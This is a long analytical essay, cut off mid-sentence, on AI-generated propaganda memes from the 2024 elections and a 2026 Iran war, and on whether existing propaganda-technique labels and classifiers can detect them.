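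The group had been making videos in Farsi with human presenters since June 2025, but few people watched them. Its audience grew quickly after it switched to Lego figures on 7 March. That growth can't be attributed to AI alone, because the group also changed its language and style, and the war had just begun.

AI let a small team work quickly. The representative said that the team had fewer than 10 people and had chosen Lego because "it is a world language", according to The Jerusalem Post. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told RTÉ News that a few years ago such videos would have taken at least several weeks to make. 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* (2026) points out that Lego-themed propaganda already existed, but that its speed and scale have changed.

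### Official American memes

Trump has posted dozens of AI-generated images and videos, some of them on the official White House account, according to New Lines. In one video he flies a fighter jet and dumps excrement on protesters. On 13 April 2026 he posted a picture of himself in a white robe, holding a glowing orb and reaching towards a man's forehead, as Christ does in paintings of healing. The picture also included an American flag and a bald eagle.

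Some of Trump's own supporters called the picture blasphemous, and the post was soon removed. Trump said he had thought it showed him as a doctor. The picture apparently had no caption to settle its meaning, so he could suggest another one. Using words to fix what a picture means, which Barthes called anchorage, would have made that excuse harder.

Many of the White House's war memes use existing footage instead of AI images. McNeil describes clips from American television shows and sports, aimed at an American audience. IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* describes videos that mix footage of airstrikes with scenes from the games *Call of Duty* and *Grand Theft Auto*. An editor could have made these with ordinary software, so a collection of "AI propaganda" that included every official war meme would mix AI-generated memes with conventionally edited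 ones.

IBTimes UK also reports more than 2 billion impressions (times a post appeared on a screen) for AI-generated content that promoted the war. That figure covers such content in general, so we can't tell from it how many people saw the government's own memes.

### Cartoons that hardly anyone shared

Before the war, most AI-generated propaganda seemed to reach very few people. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine influence campaigns for Graphika, a company that investigates them. They found that AI had let the campaigns produce more content faster, but the quality remained low and few real users responded.

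Two of the campaigns used AI-generated cartoons:

- Operation Undercut, which supports Russia, targeted Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. Its cartoons and altered videos accused President Maia Sandu and her party of corruption and of interfering in the vote. Almost all the engagement came from the campaign's own accounts and a few others that regularly boost it.
- Sneer Review, which probably originated in China, used ChatGPT to write posts and then comments on them. OpenAI exposed it in June 2025. Accounts on X that Graphika considers likely to be part of it also posted cartoons, but the posts got little response beyond artificial boosting.

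Graphika saw the Sneer Review tactic in campaigns both for and against China, so Sadek and Fulde-Hardy suspect that a company was working for several clients. If so, the people making the cartoons may not have cared about the cause.

Propaganda videos can get many views but little engagement. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels with AI-generated voices and thumbnails, collected 120 million views. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still count it as a failure, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. By views alone, Shadow Play would look more successful than the Lego videos, which reportedly got 83 million, although it had years to collect its views and they had less than a month.

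Graphika's finding about volume still holds. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) counted more than 37,000 AI-generated or manipulated items promoting Iran in the first week of the war, with over 145 million views. That averages only about 3,900 views per item, though a few popular items could account for much of the total. Cyabra sells services for detecting such campaigns, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers.

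The finding about limited reach no longer holds for every campaign. The Lego videos are one exception. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, describes two more in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). These were networks of about 20 accounts each on X, which together received more than a billion views in a month. ISD could not establish that a government was behind either network, or whether the operators wanted money or political influence.

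But the billion views cover everything the accounts posted, including posts that didn't need AI. One network's most popular post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. An AI-generated video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv got 11 million views. RRM Canada appears to cite the same billion as the reach of Iran's "AI-driven operations", which overstates what ISD found about both AI and Iran.

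McNeil calls the pro-Iran memes "slick", so quality has also improved in at least one case. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's description probably still fits most campaigns. RRM Canada thinks the Lego videos are likely the most widely viewed foreign information operation of 2026, so they are a poor guide to typical campaigns.

### Slopaganda and open fakery

Journalists often call this material "slopaganda". Klincewicz and colleagues coined the word from "propaganda" and "slop", and define it as unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. In their view it differs from older propaganda in scale, speed and scope, meaning how many different audiences it can address. A newspaper looks the same to every reader, but a propagandist with a language model could write a different message for each group, or even each person. Producing many versions of one claim may also make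 it more believable, because people tend to believe statements they have heard before.

Klincewicz and colleagues define slopaganda more narrowly than journalists do. New Lines calls Trump the "slopagandist in chief", but Klincewicz and colleagues exclude an AI-generated image he posted in 2024 that suggested Taylor Swift had endorsed him. They regard it as a single act that relied on his large following, not on many items aimed at different audiences. The Lego videos, the most successful known example, are also a doubtful case. Millions of people chose to watch or share them, so "unwanted" hardly fits. The group also showed everyone the same videos, so their success owes little to the tailoring that Klincewicz and colleagues worry about most.

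Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) question the common assumption that AI-generated propaganda works by fooling people. Their working paper, *Generative propaganda*, has the same title as the study of the Russia-linked site but is unrelated to it. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to creators, including influencers and political consultants.

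Both groups of defenders had expected a flood of deceptive fakes and saw relatively few. Daepp and colleagues sort AI-generated portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI is obvious and whether the portrayal is flattering. Their four categories can also describe material from the Iran war:

| Category | Use of AI | Portrayal | Example from the 2024 study | Similar case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
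| Soft fake | Obvious | Flattering | India's prime minister with religious imagery | Trump as a Christ-like healer |
| Deep roast | Obvious | Insulting | Opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | Lego Trump among sunken ships |
| Auth fake | Hidden | Flattering, with the subject's permission | A candidate's speech dubbed into other languages | Israel's prime minister appearing to speak Farsi |
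| Deepfake | Hidden | Insulting | A speech altered to add controversial statements | Unlabelled footage of American soldiers in Iranian captivity |

One Indian consultant said his team had made an image "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI-generated. The image could still convey its message, with less risk of a defamation case or a damaged reputation. These risks matter much less to an anonymous account or a foreign government. Creators also had a reason to present themselves to researchers as honest. Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan, where defenders were worried about foreign campaigns.

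An obviously artificial meme can still include a false claim. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Lego videos include false stories, such as Iran capturing the pilot of a downed American jet. A viewer could recognise the animation as AI-generated and still believe that the capture happened.

Deception also remained common in the war. ISD found that the two networks on X spread unlabelled AI-generated battle scenes, and that one got 43 million views for false claims that Israel's prime minister was dead. These findings are hard to reconcile with ISD's conclusion that the networks wanted to amuse people, not convince or deceive them.

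Daepp and colleagues think the main advantages of AI are that it helps a small team work in more languages, turn a written message into a video, and vary its wording so that coordinated posts look independent. The Lego videos illustrate the first two, since a small group in Tehran produced rap videos for an English-speaking audience.

### Do AI-generated memes get more attention?

Chang, Chen and colleagues, in *The Meme Is the Message* (2026), examined 239,526 Instagram images about the 2024 American presidential election, posted between 5 April and 9 August. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify memes and, separately, an OpenAI detection tool to identify AI-generated images. About 10% of the images were memes, and about 15% of those memes, roughly 3,700, were AI-generated.

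One meme put Joe Biden's head on a cyborg, with a caption about him being prepared for a debate. The caption turned a potentially flattering picture into a joke about his age. Another image showed Trump in a religious robe with a rainbow-coloured tongue and an orange gun. It had no text, and Chang and colleagues could not tell which side it favoured.

They then estimated how each feature related to likes and comments, allowing for the number of followers an account had. Meme format went with an increase of 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations. If engagement follows a bell curve, that would lift an average post from the middle of the ranking to about the 60th to 64th percentile. AI-generated images got less engagement than others. But the combination of AI and meme format had a positive effect of its own, which Chang and colleagues measured with an interaction term:

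engagement = baseline + M (if a meme) + A (if AI-generated) + I (if both)

The baseline includes the effect of followers. A positive I means that an AI-generated meme does better than the separate effects of M and A would predict. It does better than an ordinary meme only if I is larger than the penalty in A. For example, if M were 0.30, A were −0.10 and I were 0.05 (invented numbers), an ordinary meme would gain 0.30 and an AI-generated one would gain 0.25.

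Chang and colleagues call the extra boost "slight". They report in one place that it was stronger for likes, but single out comments in another. They suggest that AI images do better as memes because a person has chosen them and fitted them to a familiar format. That is plausible, but accounts that post AI-generated memes may also differ from other accounts in ways that attract likes.

The automatic labels also add uncertainty. Two assistants checked 500 images by hand and found the labels 85% to 92% accurate. Because the detector classified only about 5% of all the images as AI-generated, precision and recall for those images would be much more informative than accuracy.

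Supporters of the two parties used AI somewhat differently. AI-generated images made up 16% of posts supporting Democrats and 14% of those attacking Republicans, compared with 11% of posts supporting Republicans and 15.5% of those attacking Democrats. A collection of AI-generated memes would therefore contain praise as well as attacks, at least in an election. All these results come from one platform and from images posted between early April and early August 2024, and likes don't show that anyone changed their mind.

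### How a model makes a meme

AI systems can make a meme in two main ways. In the first, a language model comes up with the idea, writes the caption and describes the picture, and a separate image model draws it. The image model may see only the description, so the picture will probably lack any detail the description omits, even one the joke depends on. In the second, one model produces both the words and the picture, which makes it easier to fit them to each other. In both cases, a person can reject bad results, but errors still get through. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy list broken text among the common flaws of the campaigns they studied.

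Most memes used to start from a picture that people already knew. With an image generator, people can make a new picture for each message, a change that Chang and colleagues call "generative memesis". The picture can then show an accusation directly. A traditional meme might pair a photograph of Trump with a caption about Epstein, while the Lego video shows him falling into the Epstein files.

Most research on meme generation deals with an easier task, writing a caption for an existing picture. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Punchline*, trained a vision-language model to do this. The model first identifies what people usually use the picture to express, then generates several situations it might suit, and then writes a caption. A second model, trained on comparisons between memes with the same picture, scores the captions, and further training makes the first model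 more likely to write high-scoring ones.

People then rated the memes from 0 to 5:

| Model | Relevance | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before the extra training | 2.91 | 2.39 |
| GPT-4o | 3.21 | 2.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.25 | 2.81 |
| Li and colleagues' best version | 3.55 | 2.83 |

Of the measures used, relevance is the closest to how well text and image match, but it seems to cover the meme's intended theme as well as its picture. The 2025 models wrote captions that were fairly relevant but not very funny, though newer models may do better. The scores also don't show how well a caption fits a picture that a model has drawn for it.

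Models were poor at judging memes on a fixed scale. They gave nearly the same scores to good memes made by people and to memes with the text removed, so the text evidently had little effect on their scores. They did better at ranking memes that used the same picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings had a correlation of 0.72 with people's.

Some models also matched text to images too literally. For a picture of a panda holding a cup, one model that Li and colleagues trained as a judge preferred captions containing the word "coffee". Another preferred captions that treated the panda as a tired office worker, which was closer to people's choices. A simple measure of similarity between caption and picture would reward the first kind of caption and give a low score to praise for a "tireless leader" over a photograph of a sleeping minister, even though that meme depends on the mismatch.

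## Do the existing categories fit AI-generated memes?

Three tests can show whether a category fits AI-generated memes:

1. Does the definition of the technique apply to them?
2. Do people who label the memes independently choose the same labels?
3. Does a classifier trained on human-made memes still find the techniques?

A category can pass one test and fail another. For example, the definition of Transfer may cover a generated picture even if annotators disagree about when to use the label and a classifier never detects it. Checking whether a definition fits requires only the definition and some examples, while measuring annotator agreement and classifier performance requires experiments.

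The answers also depend on how much of the meme AI made, because most of the new difficulties come from new pictures. The model that Li and colleagues trained adds a caption to a familiar picture, so only the words are new. *InternVL-U* (2026) describes a model that can generate a whole meme or edit a user's picture. Its developers derived its meme training data from real internet memes, so its output may look much like them.

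### Which definitions still apply?

The definitions that Dimitrov and colleagues gave their annotators don't mention how a meme was made, but some refer to a purpose. For example, bandwagon is an attempt to persuade people to join in, and obfuscation uses "deliberately" unclear words. A language model may have no such purpose, but the person who prompts it or posts the result usually does. Annotators couldn't check the purpose behind human-made memes either, so they had to infer it from the meme.

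Twelve of the 22 labels apply unchanged to AI-generated memes, because memes mostly use these techniques in words. For example, "Crooked Carla" is name calling whether a person or a language model wrote it. The definitions of loaded language, slogans, thought-terminating cliché and obfuscation refer explicitly to words or phrases. The other eight labels are name calling, doubt, repetition, whataboutism, straw man, red herring, causal oversimplification and the black-and-white fallacy.

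A picture can still give these arguments a false premise. If a caption accuses a climate campaigner of hypocrisy, an image generator can show her boarding a private jet she never took. The picture makes the accusation look proven, but the label is whataboutism with or without it.

The other ten labels also apply, but a generated picture can use the technique by showing something that never happened:

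| Label | What a generated picture might show | What annotators have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | A famous surgeon holding a party's sign | Does the picture imply an endorsement? |
| Bandwagon | A square full of invented supporters | Does the crowd invite viewers to join, or is it background? |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Deep water in a street that had puddles | How bad was the real event? |
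| Transfer | A candidate with the pose and lighting of a painted saint | Which quality passes from what to whom? |
| Smears | A minister pocketing an envelope of cash | Does the picture accuse a recognisable person? |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | A local landmark in ruins after a rival's victory | Does the picture warn against an alternative? |
| Appeal to (strong) emotions | A crying child after an invented bombing | How strong must the emotion be? |
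| Flag-waving | Heroic soldiers raising a flag at dawn | Does national feeling serve to justify something? |
| Glittering generalities | A leader among doves and grateful families | Do the symbols flatter the leader? |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | An opponent embracing a dictator | Does the picture discredit an idea through its supporters? |

The definition of appeal to authority can still apply when the endorsement is invented. A meme can appeal to a surgeon's authority even if the surgeon never said anything. People have always been able to invent quotations, but a generated picture also shows the surgeon apparently giving the endorsement.

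Bandwagon needs a little more interpretation, because a picture of a crowd doesn't explicitly tell anyone to join it. The 2021 guidelines apply the label even without an explicit call to join. One of their examples asks whether people would vote for Clinton and reports only that 57% say yes. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PVP*, also treat bandwagon as something a picture can convey. They collected 28,454 images that encourage everyday behaviour such as doing yoga or not smoking, about half of them made with the image generator DALL-E. One of their nine strategies was to show that the behaviour is popular. Image generators let meme makers show a crowd of any size supporting any cause, without having to find a real one to photograph.

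Exaggeration is harder to judge in a generated picture, because the annotator needs to know what the real scene looked like. A politician the size of a skyscraper is plainly an exaggeration. But a picture of waist-deep water in a street looks like an ordinary news photograph, and only someone who knows how deep the flood was can tell whether it is exaggerated.

Transfer changes the most in AI-generated memes. The guidelines describe symbols superimposed on other images, such as a hammer and sickle placed next to two politicians. An annotator can point to the symbol and to the people it is meant to discredit. A generated picture might instead show the politicians wearing Soviet-style coats in a reddish light, with no separate symbol. The definition still applies, because communism's bad reputation still passes to the politicians. But the annotator has less to point to, and a second annotator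 may miss the technique and see only a winter portrait.

All 22 definitions therefore pass the first test. This holds even for cartoon-style AI propaganda, because none of the definitions requires a photograph.

### What no label covers

Propaganda technique labels can apply correctly to a meme and still miss much of what makes it manipulative. Four features of AI-generated propaganda have no label of their own. Two are visible in a single meme, and the other two can be seen only by comparing several memes or knowing who received them.

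| Feature | Where it appears | Closest label | What the label misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated visual evidence | One meme, though often not visibly | Smears or appeal to authority | The event never happened |
| A playful style that makes violence entertaining | One meme | Minimisation | Viewers enjoy the violence |
| Many variants of one message | A collection of memes | Repetition | The repeats are in different posts |
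| Tailoring to an audience | A collection, plus information on who saw what | None | Other people got a different version |

Fabricated evidence matters because a picture can work as proof. The label Smears covers both a meme whose caption accuses a minister of taking bribes and a meme with a realistic picture of the minister taking the money. Readers may doubt the accusation in the caption, but the picture seems to settle the question.

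Minimisation partly covers playful violence, since the guidelines' examples include passing off an insult as a joke. An annotator could argue that toy soldiers make real deaths seem trivial. But minimisation does not describe a video that shows the destruction as enormous and still makes it fun to watch. Appeal to (strong) emotions could apply if amusement counts as a strong positive emotion. The same label would then cover a dancing toy general and a weeping child, so readers would learn very little about either from it.

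In interviews for Daepp and colleagues' *Generative propaganda*, creators and fact-checkers described both campaign features. One is "AIPasta", in which an operator uses AI to reword a message many times instead of copying and pasting it. An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice identical posts and conclude that someone has paid for them. In Taiwan, a burst of AI-reworded posts followed a government alert about a satellite launch, which the English translation mistakenly called a missile.

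Daepp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see genuine consensus in AIPasta than in copied messages. Together, the posts work like a bandwagon appeal, but an annotator who looked at them one at a time might never use that label.

The other campaign feature is tailoring, which they call "precision propaganda". In India, for example, creators matched the pictures in a video to the caste and occupation of the intended viewers. Two versions of a video could have the same labels, and neither version would show that the other existed.

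It is less clear how much tailoring helps. Kim and colleagues asked 2,521 Koreans to rate how strongly images motivated them. Their software's predictions had a correlation of 0.23 with the ratings when they used no information about the viewer, and 0.25 when they also used the viewer's values. Adding the viewer's values therefore improved the predictions only slightly, at least for everyday advice, though the result may be different for politics.

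### Is any of this new?

One reply is that propagandists faked pictures long before AI. Soviet retouchers removed the police chief Nikolai Yezhov from a photograph with Stalin after Yezhov fell from power, and political cartoons are far older. Daepp and colleagues point out that people could often make realistic fakes with cheap conventional tools before generative AI. Another reply is that the technique lists were never meant to judge whether a meme is true or how it is distributed.

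A list of rhetorical techniques isn't wrong because it omits forgery. Adding "AI-generated" as a 23rd technique would be odd, since people also use image generators for honest purposes such as teaching.

But the reply doesn't show that the labels are as useful as before. They don't mention when a scene is invented, which matters little if few memes contain one but omits the most important fact about a large share of memes if many do. Producing variants and tailored versions also used to take staff, so most people who studied one popular meme were probably seeing much the same message as everyone else. It is now riskier to assume this. The four features need their own records alongside the technique labels, because a longer list of techniques can't capture them all.

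### The mayor in the boat

Suppose an image generator produces a realistic picture of a mayor asleep in a rowing boat on a flooded street, captioned "The mayor on Tuesday." The event never happened.

That caption was a plain report under a genuine photograph of the mayor in the flooded street. The AI-generated picture now conveys an accusation by itself, and the caption only has to present it calmly as fact.

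Two careful annotators would find no technique in the text. With the whole meme in front of them, they could consider these labels:

| Label | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Smears | The mayor appears to neglect the city in an emergency | Hardly any |
| Doubt | The picture raises the question of whether he is fit for office | It adds little to Smears |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Sleeping in a boat is an extreme way to show a slow response | It fits only if the scene is a caricature, not a report |
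| Appeal to (strong) emotions | The flood may upset residents | The picture shows nobody suffering |
| Transfer | The boat may suggest a holiday | The mayor already looks lazy without help from a symbol |
| Causal oversimplification | One man gets the blame | The picture shows him ignoring the flood, not causing it |

Smears is the only label that both annotators should choose. Doubt and Exaggeration are defensible, and the last three are weak. If one annotator chose Smears and Exaggeration and the other chose Smears and Doubt, their F1 would be only 0.50, even though neither had made a mistake.

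Whether annotators choose the exaggeration label also depends on what they know about the picture. If the mayor really had fallen asleep in a boat, the picture would show what happened, and the label wouldn't fit. Someone who recognises the picture as AI-generated may choose different labels from someone who takes it for a photograph. The 2021 guidelines don't address this, because there was no reason to when they were written. Teams annotating AI-generated memes would need to decide whether to tell their annotators where a picture came from.

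Now suppose the mayor, the boat and the street are all made of toy bricks. The smears and exaggeration labels still apply, but nobody would mistake the picture for evidence. The two versions could have the same labels, even though a fact-checker should probably respond only to the realistic one.

The calm caption also makes the manipulation harder for software to detect. On the Arabic memes that Kmainasi and colleagues used, text-only classifiers did better than image-only ones. A system that relies mostly on the words would find almost no sign of manipulation in this caption.

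Better instructions could help a vision-language model. Luo and colleagues told theirs to check whether text and image agree or contrast, and to treat a contrast as possible irony or exaggeration instead of noise. That would help if the caption were "He looks after our city", but the actual caption, "The mayor on Tuesday", doesn't contradict the image. Their instructions also tell the model to look at actions, and the action matters most in this meme.

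### Can people apply the labels reliably?

No published study seems to measure how well annotators agree on technique labels for AI-generated memes. The closest evidence is about a different task, deciding whether an image is unsafe.

In *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers labelled 5,815 images from the web and 7,117 from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. Both sets came from searches for terms related to violence, hate, deception and other categories in OpenAI's content policy. The labellers' agreement (kappa) was almost the same for the web images (0.49) as for the AI-generated ones (0.46).

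However, the annotators marked 13% of the web images and 29% of the AI-generated ones as impossible to classify, for example because they were blurry or their text was unreadable. Newer image generators garble text much less often, so this gap has probably shrunk. The images also weren't memes, and choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" is much easier than choosing among 22 techniques.

Agreement could plausibly be either better or worse on AI-generated memes. Kim and colleagues found that the DALL-E images in their collection matched the intended reason for a behaviour better than images from a Google search did. A meme generated for one message may likewise be easier to interpret than one built around whatever photograph was available.

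On the other hand, a generated picture contains details that nobody chose. If someone asks for a picture of a candidate giving a speech, the model may add a cheering crowd and a row of flags. One annotator may label these bandwagon and flag-waving, while another dismisses them as scenery. In a human-made meme, the maker at least picked a photograph with flags in it. Agreement is likely to fall most for transfer, since it was already low for human-made Ukrainian memes, and the two elements that transfer links are harder to tell apart when they are blended into one scene.

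### Does a classifier trained on human-made memes still work?

No published study seems to have tested this directly for propaganda techniques either. There are good reasons to expect a drop, because AI-generated memes differ from the training data, which researchers call distribution shift.

The pictures in AI-generated memes can differ from those in the existing collections. Dimitrov and colleagues removed cartoons in 2021 and kept the rule about photographs in 2024, so both collections contain few, if any, toy figures or painted saints. A classifier trained on either one may have learned to associate Smears with press photographs of politicians. A toy politician has the same role in a meme as a photographed one, but very different shapes and colours.

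The mix of techniques can also change, and this can lower a score even if the classifier handles each kind of meme exactly as well as before. Suppose that it finds 80% of the memes that contain smears and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| Share of memes with smears | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, as in the 2024 English collection | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
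| 5% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

As smears become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the memes flagged as smears. A collection of AI-generated memes with many flattering portraits could therefore produce a low F1 for Smears even if AI generation made the memes no harder to classify. So researchers who compare human-made and AI-generated memes should report how common each technique is in both.

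Both kinds of shift can happen without AI. The models that Andrushko and colleagues tested did much worse on Ukrainian wartime memes than on older American ones, though people had made both. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIND* that detectors trained on labelled examples struggle with new memes because memes keep changing. Their method instead looks up similar memes in an unlabelled collection and has several AI agents debate the answer. An unlabelled collection is easier to keep current, but it will help less if every meme has a new picture.

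### Evidence from other classifiers

Qu and colleagues tested eight image classifiers on their web and AI-generated images. One of them, Q16, was trained only on real-world images. Another, GPT-4V, is a general vision-language model that classified the images by following written instructions. Newer models have since replaced it. The table gives F1 scores for some of the categories.

| Category | Q16: web | Q16: AI | GPT-4V: web | GPT-4V: AI |
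|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Deception | 0.762 | 0.384 | 0.827 | 0.422 |
| Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Political | 0.271 | 0.597 | 0.605 | 0.909 |

Scores fell sharply for hateful images but rose for political and shocking ones, and GPT-4V's overall F1 barely changed, from 0.712 to 0.707. The scores of Q16 and GPT-4V also moved in the same direction in all nine categories that both cover, although the two models work very differently. This suggests that much of the change comes from differences in the images, such as how many in each category are unsafe and how obvious they are. If training on real-world images were the main cause, Q16's scores should have fallen more consistently than GPT-4V's.

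Training data seems to matter for some classifiers. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on AI-generated images, detected violence better in AI-generated images (F1 of 0.533) than in web images (0.247), whereas Q16 and GPT-4V did better on the web images. However, MultiHeaded still did worse on AI-generated hate than on hate from the web.

A smaller experiment tested the effect of style while keeping content the same. Qu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to turn real images that a classifier had judged correctly into oil paintings at six increasing strengths. They also made versions cut into a grid. After discarding images whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The three classifiers they tested, all trained on real images, generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger.

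The classifiers got all the starting images right, so accuracy could only go down, but random errors alone wouldn't explain why it generally fell further as the painting effect grew stronger. This is the best available evidence that a classifier trained on photographs can miss the same content in another style, and a toy-brick scene is further from a photograph than a light oil-painting effect is. The evidence is still indirect for memes, because the images had no captions and the task wasn't to detect propaganda techniques.

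Turning the picture into words might reduce the problem, because a description such as "a mayor asleep in a boat on a flooded street" fits a photograph, a painting or a toy scene equally well. Kim and colleagues predicted ratings with software that used GPT-4o's descriptions instead of the images, and it did about equally well on DALL-E and Google images. That fits the idea but doesn't prove it, because the software had been trained on both kinds of image and its predictions were weak for both.

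The captions of AI-generated memes may bring a shift of their own. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, had four language models rewrite persuasive texts or write new ones from short summaries. They then asked the same four models to tell persuasive from non-persuasive texts. Compared with the human-written originals, average F1 in English changed as follows:

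| How the model produced the text | Change in detection F1 |
|---|---|
| Wrote freely from a summary | 9.75% higher |
| Made the persuasion stronger | 5.33% higher |
| Paraphrased the original | 0.67% lower |
| Made the persuasion subtler | 20.42% lower |

Whether AI-written persuasion is easier or harder to detect depends on what the operator asks for. A calm caption is closest to the subtle rewriting, which was hardest for detectors to identify. The subtle texts still seem to have been persuasive. Two people checked 400 of the generated texts and agreed that about 98% were persuasive and followed the instruction, although they must have known what the instruction was.

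The higher scores may slightly overstate how well the detectors recognise persuasion. Only the persuasive texts seem to have had AI-written versions, so a detector that tends to mistake polished AI prose for persuasion would score well on that comparison without recognising persuasion any better.

The texts averaged 65 to 87 words, much longer than most meme captions, and the detectors only had to decide whether a text was persuasive, not name the technique. The news-trained classifiers in *When Agents Persuade* had to recognise particular techniques in AI-written articles, and they agreed reasonably well with experts on most of them. The text studies suggest that old classifiers will still find blatant techniques in AI-written captions but may miss restrained ones, though less is known about the pictures.

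### Training on synthetic memes

If human-made memes are poor training data for detecting manipulation in AI-generated ones, researchers could add AI-generated memes to the training set. These could also provide more examples of rare techniques. The 2021 collection has only five cases of bandwagon, for example, and an image generator could produce hundreds in an afternoon.

Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025), in *Labels or Input?*, tried something similar with the Hateful Memes collection. They selected memes that were hateful only because of their captions. One model described the picture, another wrote a harmless caption, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew a new meme from the two. This produced 2,479 harmless counterparts, which they added to the training data for ten classifiers. These are some of the F1 scores:

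| Classifier | Input | Original training data | With synthetic memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Text | 47.2 | 52.5 |
| BERT | Text | 55.5 | 58.0 |
| BEiT | Image | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| DeiT | Image | 52.6 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Both | 69.6 | 71.3 |

Most classifiers improved a little, but the margins of error overlap for most of these pairs, and accuracy usually changed by around one percentage point. The larger training set had about 16% more memes, which may account for some of the gain. The text-only classifiers did not use the new pictures, so their gain must have come from the captions or the extra data.

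A more serious concern is that all the synthetic memes were harmless:

| | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | Many | Many |
| AI-generated | None | Up to 2,479 |

Singh and colleagues understandably avoided generating hateful memes for ethical reasons, so their training data had no AI-generated hateful memes. A classifier trained on this data could learn that memes in Gemini's drawing style are harmless, and might then let through an AI-generated hateful meme. The test memes came from the original collection, so the scores couldn't reveal this shortcut.

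Researchers could easily make the same mistake with a rare propaganda technique. Suppose they add 500 AI-generated bandwagon memes to the five human-made ones, and every other meme in the data is human-made. A classifier that labels anything AI-generated as bandwagon would find 500 of the 505 cases with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.995. If 50 of the next 1,000 AI-generated memes use bandwagon, the same classifier will label all 1,000 as bandwagon and be wrong 95% of the time.

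To prevent this, researchers need AI-generated memes with and without each technique, ideally in matching pairs. An editing model like the one in *InternVL-U* could make a pair by changing only the size of the crowd in a picture of a rally. Both versions should go through the model, or the classifier could learn to recognise traces of editing. Researchers could do this for many techniques without producing usable political propaganda if they used harmless subjects, such as the everyday advice in Kim and colleagues' collection.

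Qu and colleagues' classifier, PerspectiveVision, shows that a mixed training set can work. They trained it on safe and unsafe images from both sources, and it did better than the existing classifiers on five other image collections, some of them AI-generated. It was also larger than most of the classifiers they compared it with, so the training data may not fully explain its better results.

People would still have to check the synthetic memes. When Singh and colleagues had 200 of those they generated reviewed, seven had no caption, and others had misspellings or pictures that didn't match the words. In one case, the original meme showed a person with a disability and the new one didn't, so the model had removed the detail that identified the meme's target.

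A classifier trained on memes from one generator could learn how that generator draws crowds or flags, even if the training set is balanced. Researchers can test for this by training on memes from some generators and testing on memes from another. They would have to repeat the test as new image models come out, because propagandists can switch generators much faster than annotators can label a new collection.

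## What can technique labels be used for in practice?

Platforms could use technique labels to remove posts or down-rank them (show them to fewer people). Readers could see the labels next to posts. Researchers could use them to study campaigns, and AI developers could use them to test or train their models. A wrong label does much more harm in some of these uses than in others, so the accuracy a detector needs depends on how its labels are used.

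### Removing and down-ranking posts

Suppose people post a million memes on a platform and 1% of them are manipulative. A detector finds 80% of the manipulative memes and wrongly flags 10% of the others. These rates are hypothetical.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Other | 99,000 | 891,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 107,000 | 893,000 | 1,000,000 |

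Only about 7% of the flags are right (8,000 of 107,000). For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most 8,000 of the other memes, or about 0.8% of them.

Tests on existing collections can hide this problem. In the yes-or-no task of the 2024 competition, Dimitrov and colleagues used 2,250 English memes, of which 1,500 had at least one technique. In a collection of the same size with 1,500 manipulative memes, the same detector would flag 1,200 memes correctly and 75 wrongly, so 94% of its flags would be right.

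False alarms would probably be most common among satire and protest memes. Satire exaggerates and mocks, while protest memes rely on slogans and charged words. A meme can use such techniques without being propaganda, so a detector could name them correctly and still be wrong to flag the meme as manipulative. If 100,000 of the 990,000 harmless memes were satire or protest, and the detector flagged half of those 100,000, they would account for 50,000 of the 99,000 false alarms while making up about a tenth of the harmless memes.

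Dimitrov and colleagues warn that people could use their 2021 collection to moderate memes unfairly, based on biases that may be related to demographics. They say human moderators would be needed to prevent this. They also accept that deciding which techniques a meme uses is subjective, so some bias in their labels is inevitable.

However, human review of the 107,000 flagged memes would take nearly 1,800 hours at one minute per meme. Reviewers may also excuse propaganda they agree with, as annotators did in the 2019 tests.

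A written explanation with each flag might help reviewers. Kmainasi and colleagues trained a model that writes one, but they rewarded it partly for how closely its explanations resembled reference explanations that GPT-4o had written and people had checked. The model could therefore learn to write a plausible explanation that isn't the real reason for its answer.

With error rates like these, a platform could reasonably use the labels to decide which memes a moderator reviews first, but not to remove or down-rank memes automatically. Down-ranking is milder than removal, but the person who posted the meme may not notice it and so can't appeal.

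### Studying campaigns

A researcher who studies a campaign may only need to know how common a technique is, not which memes use it. The same detector can be much more useful for this, because the researcher can correct for its errors. The share of memes that it flags is

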